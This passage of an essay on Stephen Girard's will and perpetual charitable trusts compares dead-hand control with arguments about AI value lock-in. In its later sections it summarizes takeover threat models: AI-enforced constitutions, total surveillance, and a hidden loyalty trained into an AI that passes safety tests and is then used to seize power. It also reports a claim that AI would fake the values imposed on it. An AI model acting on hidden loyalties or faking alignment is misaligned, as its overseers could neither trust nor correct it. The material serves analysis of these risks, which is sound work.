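The attorney general had supported the Board in the Orphans' Court but defended the refusal on appeal, arguing that a court need not grant cy pres "at the first whiff of trouble". The alumni association opposed the plan throughout, although O'Keefe's court had refused to make it a party. In WHYY's *Judge*, a local news report on the 2014 ruling, the student body president, Brandon Dixon, said that living at the college kept pupils away from trouble in their neighborhoods. Most of the pupils by then were Black. Girard's will had once excluded Black children,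 but its terms now prevented the trustees from carrying out their plan for the school.

The Board still governs the college and manages about 116 trusts in all, according to Girard College's *Governance* page. In 2026 the college takes boys and girls from first through twelfth grade and boards them five days a week. They have gone home at weekends since 2009, when the Board made that change without approval.

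### When removing a term ends the gift

Girard's trust survived the loss of its racial restriction, but the trust for the whites-only park in Macon, Georgia, did not. After the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1966 that the park could not exclude Black people, the Georgia courts held that its donor, Senator Augustus Bacon, had cared so much about separating the races that an integrated park would not serve his purpose. They therefore refused to apply cy pres, declared that the trust had failed and gave the land to Bacon's heirs.

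The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that result in *Evans v. Abney* (1970). Justice Black reasoned that the Georgia courts had not discriminated, because Black and white residents alike had lost the park. Justice Brennan dissented, arguing that the Constitution did not allow a public park to close just to avoid integration.

Girard College's property could also have gone back to Girard's family if a court had reasoned, as Georgia's did, that "white" was essential to the founder's purpose. Stern had come close to that view in 1956. The heirs would still have struggled to win, because they had lost every suit since the 1830s and the will's gift over named governments, not relatives. Pennsylvania's 2006 statute now generally keeps a trust going when its charitable purpose becomes unlawful, and prevents the property from going back to the founder's family.

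### Should founders be able to bind later generations?

Stern defended Girard's restriction as a matter of freedom. He quoted the line "a man's prejudices are a part of his liberty" from an older Pennsylvania decision, and held that courts may enforce a lawful will however intolerant it is. On this argument, an owner may give to whomever he likes while alive, so his executor may do the same for him after his death. But a living donor can change his mind and has to live among the people he offends, and neither was true of Girard after he died in 1831. His freedom is a much stronger reason for letting him leave money to white orphans than for having a court turn away two Black boys more than 120 years later.

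Thomas Jefferson rejected the premise. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, which Lechterman discusses, he wrote that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and enjoy its fruits but not destroy it. Jefferson compared generations to independent nations, none of which may govern another. Lechterman adds that we tolerate our contemporaries' charitable projects partly because they tolerate ours, but that we have no way to respond to the dead.

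Jefferson's principle would have opened Girard College to Black boys, but it would also have let the Board close the dormitories in 2014. It treats the living as one party, but they were usually divided over Girard's will. In the 1950s Pennsylvania judges chose to keep his restriction to white boys over the objections of the city, the state and the excluded boys. In 2014 pupils and alumni cited the will against the Board.

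Lechterman accepts that the dead have no natural rights but thinks honoring their wishes can benefit everyone else. People can keep their savings for illness and old age, then give away what remains. They may also work and save more if they can choose what happens to the money. Donors particularly like to support their own specific ideas, so a law that allowed only general purposes might discourage giving.

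Girard clearly cared about specifics, but it is harder to believe that he would have kept his money from the orphans had he known that one word of his will would lapse after 137 years. The incentive argument is stronger for the boarding requirement, because a founder who expects trustees to turn his boarding school into a day school within a few decades has reason to hesitate before giving.

In an 1833 essay, John Stuart Mill proposed a compromise in which perpetual trusts would be reviewed after a fixed period, only obsolete terms would be revised, and the new use would stay close to the old one. As Lechterman explains, Mill doubted that even a prudent person could foresee what would be useful twenty or thirty years after death, but he also feared that officials who could change trusts freely would raid them to cover gaps in public budgets.

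Philadelphia's experience supports both of Mill's worries. Girard misjudged how long a mining lease needed to be, and the city, as his trustee, could gain by spending less on the school. Yet Mill's review would probably have left the racial restriction in place because, though unjust, it was not obsolete in his sense. There were always plenty of poor white boys without fathers. Stern refused to apply cy pres in 1956 for that reason, noting that the college had more qualified applicants than places.

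Lechterman's own proposal has a similar problem. He wants the law to revise terms that rest on plainly false beliefs and to protect those that reflect reasonable but disputed judgments, because later generations can learn from ideas they would not have chosen. Girard's clergy ban and his belief in boarding both fall into the protected group. Lechterman also wants every perpetual trust to be reviewed periodically, because under present law a review happens only when someone with standing brings a case.

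Racial exclusion from a school is a different kind of problem because it concerns basic justice. Lechterman argues that charitable trusts rarely threaten a generation's control over matters of justice, since a well-functioning democracy can always override them by legislation. But that safeguard works only when the majority wants to use it. In 1959, Pennsylvania's legislature used its power to help the trustees who were keeping Black boys out.

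Justice Musmanno thought that Girard himself had trusted later generations. In a passage from his 1958 dissent that Castille quotes, he noted that Girard left "many details" to the city with "more confidence" because he expected Philadelphians to choose their officials carefully. Musmanno concluded that the "best sentinels" over the gift were the representatives of the people it was meant to benefit. His argument is stronger for matters that Girard left open, such as much of the college's organization, than for admissions, where Girard chose his words exactly. Yet in 2014 the public board overseeing the gift wanted to send the boarders home.

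## What does the case show about locking in values with advanced AI?

Girard depended on trustees to carry out his will, judges to interpret it and legislators to leave it alone, and over 137 years many of them came to disagree with him. The worry about advanced AI is that it might let a future founder do without such people.

### The argument that AI could make values permanent

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the fullest version of the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They assume that there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that people could use AGI to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They claim only that this is feasible, not that it is likely. The institution would have to preserve a detailed statement of its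 values, carry it out faithfully and stop anyone from disrupting it.

Preserving the founder's values looks like the easiest part of lock-in. Any text leaves gaps, so one proposal is to store a mind instead, either a digital copy of a human brain or an AI system that can judge new situations by those values. Computers can detect and correct copying errors, so the stored mind need not degrade. With copies in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate destruction could wipe it out.

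Faithful execution is harder, because nobody yet knows how to give an AI system exactly the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues expect a solution, given enough time and effort, partly because lock-in requires solving only an easy version of the problem. AI of roughly human ability would be enough, and an institution that could ban rival systems would be free to use slow, expensive methods to check its own.

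The systems might still drift, because they would have to keep learning and their values might be hard to separate from everything else they learn, as human values seem to be. To limit this, the institution could frequently reset them to a tested state, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and take majority votes among copies with different histories. If a particular argument kept changing their minds, the institution could keep them from encountering it or, in the extreme case, halt progress in philosophy.

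Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution could resist disruption if it started with uncontested military and economic power. Its AI systems would do all the work it needed, so a strike could not hurt it, and there could be enough of them to watch every human. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space. Finnveden and colleagues consider their claims about preservation and disruption solid, but they are less sure about faithful execution because they cannot identify and exclude every source of drift.

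Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how a dominant government could use AGI to lock in a constitution. The government would write the constitution, train an AGI to enforce it, and design its police and military robots to obey it. As the working systems learned and changed, the government would reload the original AGI to check that they were still loyal. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means. He adds that rulers who could design the next generation's preferences might not need surveillance, because their subjects would never want to rebel.

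### Girard's trust and the three requirements

Nobody appears to have compared this argument with Girard's will in print, although Girard tried to meet all three requirements with the means available in 1830.

The text of Girard's will survived intact. It left gaps, such as the undefined word "orphan", but a stored copy of his mind could have filled them at once. In *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?* (2025), the trusts lawyer Steve Murphy describes something close to this. A founder could train an AI on their emails, journals and answers to hypothetical cases, and trustees could then consult it. One of Murphy's examples is Beryl Buck, who left a fortune to the needy of one California county. The fund grew enormously, its trustees wanted to help other counties too, and the courts had to work out what Buck would have wanted.

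A founder who can still answer questions could also change detailed instructions that no longer serve their goals. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, founders who try to micromanage a trust become less likely to achieve their goals, because circumstances change. Girard limited leases to five years, for example, and a digital Girard could have approved longer ones.

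But a digital copy of Girard could also have answered questions about race. Judge McLaughlin could suppose that Girard would welcome a college open to all races partly because Girard was not there to contradict him. A digital copy probably would have contradicted him, given the rest of the will. If the copy had first studied the intervening 137 years, it might have changed its mind. An institution that feared value drift could then have treated the change as a fault and restored the older version.

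Girard's trustees, public and private, upheld the will's racial restriction until federal courts overruled them. They were less careful about following its terms on plain building, the clergy ban and weekend boarding. An AI trustee with no budget worries or preference for grand architecture might have obeyed those terms too, but it could hardly have upheld the racial restriction more faithfully.

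The law would still limit such a trustee. Murphy thinks that software cannot currently serve as a trustee, because it is not a legal person and nobody can sue it. His workaround is to appoint a company whose human manager must follow the AI's directions. Someone would also have to be able to take the trustee to court. Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law’s Beneficiary Problem*, argues that trust law traditionally required identifiable beneficiaries in order to provide such a person. Yet the law now permits several kinds of trust without them, and would probably permit a trust to maintain an AI companion forever. Catanzaro (2024), in *Algorithmic Dead Hands*, fears that AI will give the dead unprecedented control over property and heirs, and wants lawmakers to reconsider their decision to loosen the old limits on perpetual control.

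Pennsylvania's attorney general had the power to enforce Girard's trust, but opposed its racial restriction in the 1950s. An AI enforcer might never have turned against the restriction.

Girard's precautions failed on the third requirement because they guarded against a careless or dishonest city but not against a change in the federal constitution. The will's text was intact and the trustees were loyal, but the Fourteenth Amendment, as federal courts applied it between 1957 and 1968, still defeated the restriction. An AI trustee would not have changed that result. Its refusal to admit Black boys on the city's behalf would have been just as unconstitutional, and it would have received the same court order.

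AI could have closed the gaps in Girard's will and made his trustees more reliable, but neither the gaps nor the trustees' unreliability ended the racial restriction.

### When the founder controls the state

The comparison is limited because Girard was a private citizen whose charity depended on a state that could change its law. People who worry about AI lock-in mostly fear someone who controls the state, or AI systems that do not depend on it.

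*Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, warns that people who gained power through AI would probably use it to secure their regime. *Here Are The Pathways*, by the nonprofit Formation Research, describes one way someone could gain such power. Someone gives a widely used AI system a hidden loyalty during training. The system passes its safety tests because the loyalty shows only in particular situations, and it spreads through critical infrastructure. Whoever it is loyal to then uses it to seize power, and AI surveillance makes organized opposition nearly impossible. Unlike Pennsylvania's judges, whom the U.S. Supreme Court could overrule, such a ruler would answer to no higher court.

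Girard's restriction ended because legislators, city officials and federal judges outside the college had changed their minds, and the college had to obey some of them. A government run by loyal AI might not need these people. It could monitor demonstrators, and its highest judge could be a copy of the system the founder trained.

The same history also gives some support to the fear of lock-in. MacAskill points out that a powerful group may keep its values in place simply because it never wants to change them. Pennsylvania's courts and legislature were in roughly that position after 1957, since they could have let the restriction go but chose to support it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) applies a similar concern to AI, arguing that values built into systems of government could outlast the moral views of the people who live under them.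 In Pennsylvania, a federal court could eventually intervene.

The US Constitution is a better precedent than a private will for locking in the values of a whole state. MacAskill suggests that its framers might have shaped the very long term if the United States leads in AI and builds its liberal values into AGI-enforced institutions. But the framers, unlike Girard, allowed for amendments, and opponents of Girard's restriction relied on one of them. Finnveden and colleagues also see a case for institutions that resist all changes except those from approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection.

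Lock-in might also happen without a founder. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which chatbots learn from human writing, people learn from the chatbots, and both become more confident in what they already believed. The paper models the loop mathematically and simulates it with AI agents. It also reports lasting drops in the variety of ideas in real users' chatbot messages after new GPT versions were released. Girard's will is little help for understanding this danger, because there would be no text to reinterpret or trustee to sue.

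### Doubts about AI lock-in

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that immortality does not produce stable values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not age as people do, but programmers keep changing it and it still decays. Hanson adds that immortal beings could keep competing, so permanent lock-in would require one power with stable values to take over the world. He doubts that a single AI system will rise fast enough to do that.

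Philadelphia is a good example of Hanson's point about cities. The corporation that Girard chose as his trustee survived, but its opinions changed. Finnveden and colleagues would answer that a city's opinions change because new people keep running it, and that AI staff would not have to age, die or hand over to successors. That is a fair answer if their methods for preventing drift work, but drift is the part of their argument they are least sure about.

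Institutions that had each locked in their own values might still compete. A reader of MacAskill's summary of his essay, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, asked whether natural selection would then decide among them. MacAskill's essay says several powers could survive, each keeping its share indefinitely, if defending territory becomes much easier than attacking it, as might happen between distant stars. But he notes that past advantages for defenders, such as castles, were temporary, and nobody knows whether advanced technology will favor defense permanently.

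Another doubt is whether AI systems would keep the values they were given. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that advanced AI would only pretend to hold values its makers had forced on it, while looking for a way to remove them. It proposes instead that humans and AI respect each other's autonomy. If its prediction is right, a founder could not rely on AI trustees, but the rest of humanity might be no safer. Finnveden and colleagues think that if people keep building more capable AI without solving alignment, the likely result is a world run by AI systems whose values nobody chose.

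A broader reason for doubt is that no central authority has ever had much control over how a civilization's values develop. Nobody decided in advance that farming would spread or that large states would form. Aligned AI might not change this if people and groups still competed and copied each other. The AI systems would then serve their users faithfully while the users' values changed. This seems a strong objection to lock-in by accident or by a single company. It is weaker against lock-in by a world government that deliberately suppresses competition, and Hanson himself regards strong central powers as the greater danger. He criticizes MacAskill for wanting institutions powerful enough to limit competition while humanity reflects on its values, because such institutions could end up locking in those values.

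### What a yearly risk would imply

The racial restriction was in force for 120 years after the college opened. As an illustration, suppose a term like this has a constant 1-in-120 chance of being overridden each year. Its chance of lasting *n* years is then (1 − 1/120)ⁿ, which is about 0.02 percent for 1,000 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million, or about 12,000 times lower.

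One case cannot establish the yearly risk that a term like Girard's will fail. Even if that risk were constant, a single term that lasted 120 years would be compatible, by the usual 95 percent standard, with a yearly risk anywhere from about 1 in 33 to 1 in 4,700. At the lowest of these risks, the term would have about an 80 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. The risk to Girard's restriction also changed over time. The Fourteenth Amendment did not exist for the college's first twenty years, and the risk rose sharply after *Brown* in 1954.

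With AI, the risk might fall over time instead. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which rulers secure their power for ten years, use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. If they had a 5 percent chance of failing at each stage, they would have about a 42 percent chance of getting through seventeen stages, which would take them past a million years. If they instead faced a 5 percent risk every decade, their chance of lasting 1,000 years would be 0.6 percent. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether rulers can keep improving their defenses faster than new threats appear. Girard could add no defenses after his death in 1831. His defenders improvised in 1957 and 1959, but they gained only about eleven years.

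Finnveden and colleagues use similar arithmetic to argue that some lock-in is likely eventually. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, it will almost certainly enter one given enough time. With a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, the probability would exceed 99.99 percent after 100,000 years. The argument assumes that permanent states are possible, which Hanson and others dispute.

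### The terms that nobody hears about

Any estimate from history also has a selection problem. Girard's racial restriction is famous because it led to Supreme Court cases and street protests, and then was overturned. Restrictions that trustees quietly obey rarely attract lawyers or historians. The *Jotwell* review notes that courts in general "still bend over backwards" to respect founders' intentions, so many old terms that few people have heard of may still be in force. Even at Girard College, the boarding requirement has outlasted the racial one but received far less national attention.

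*AGI and Lock-in* has some of the same bias in its historical examples. It lists spectacular failures, which makes permanence look rarer than it may have been. The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to end the worship of every god but Aten, and later Egyptians demolished his monuments. Nazi Germany proclaimed a "Thousand-Year Reich" that lasted twelve years. Finnveden and colleagues use such cases to explain why attempts at lock-in failed, and argue that AI could remove many of the causes.

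Selection can also work in the other direction, because Girard's trust may have been unusually durable, even though its best-known term failed. Few founders had his money or legal advice, and many smaller charities must have run out of money or merged within a few decades, leaving little trace.

A better estimate would take every charitable bequest made in one place and period, such as Pennsylvania in the 1830s, and track each restriction until it lapsed or, if it never did, to the present. That would show how long founders' terms usually last when courts and legislatures can change them. It would not measure the risk of lock-in under a regime that controlled the courts and legislatures itself.
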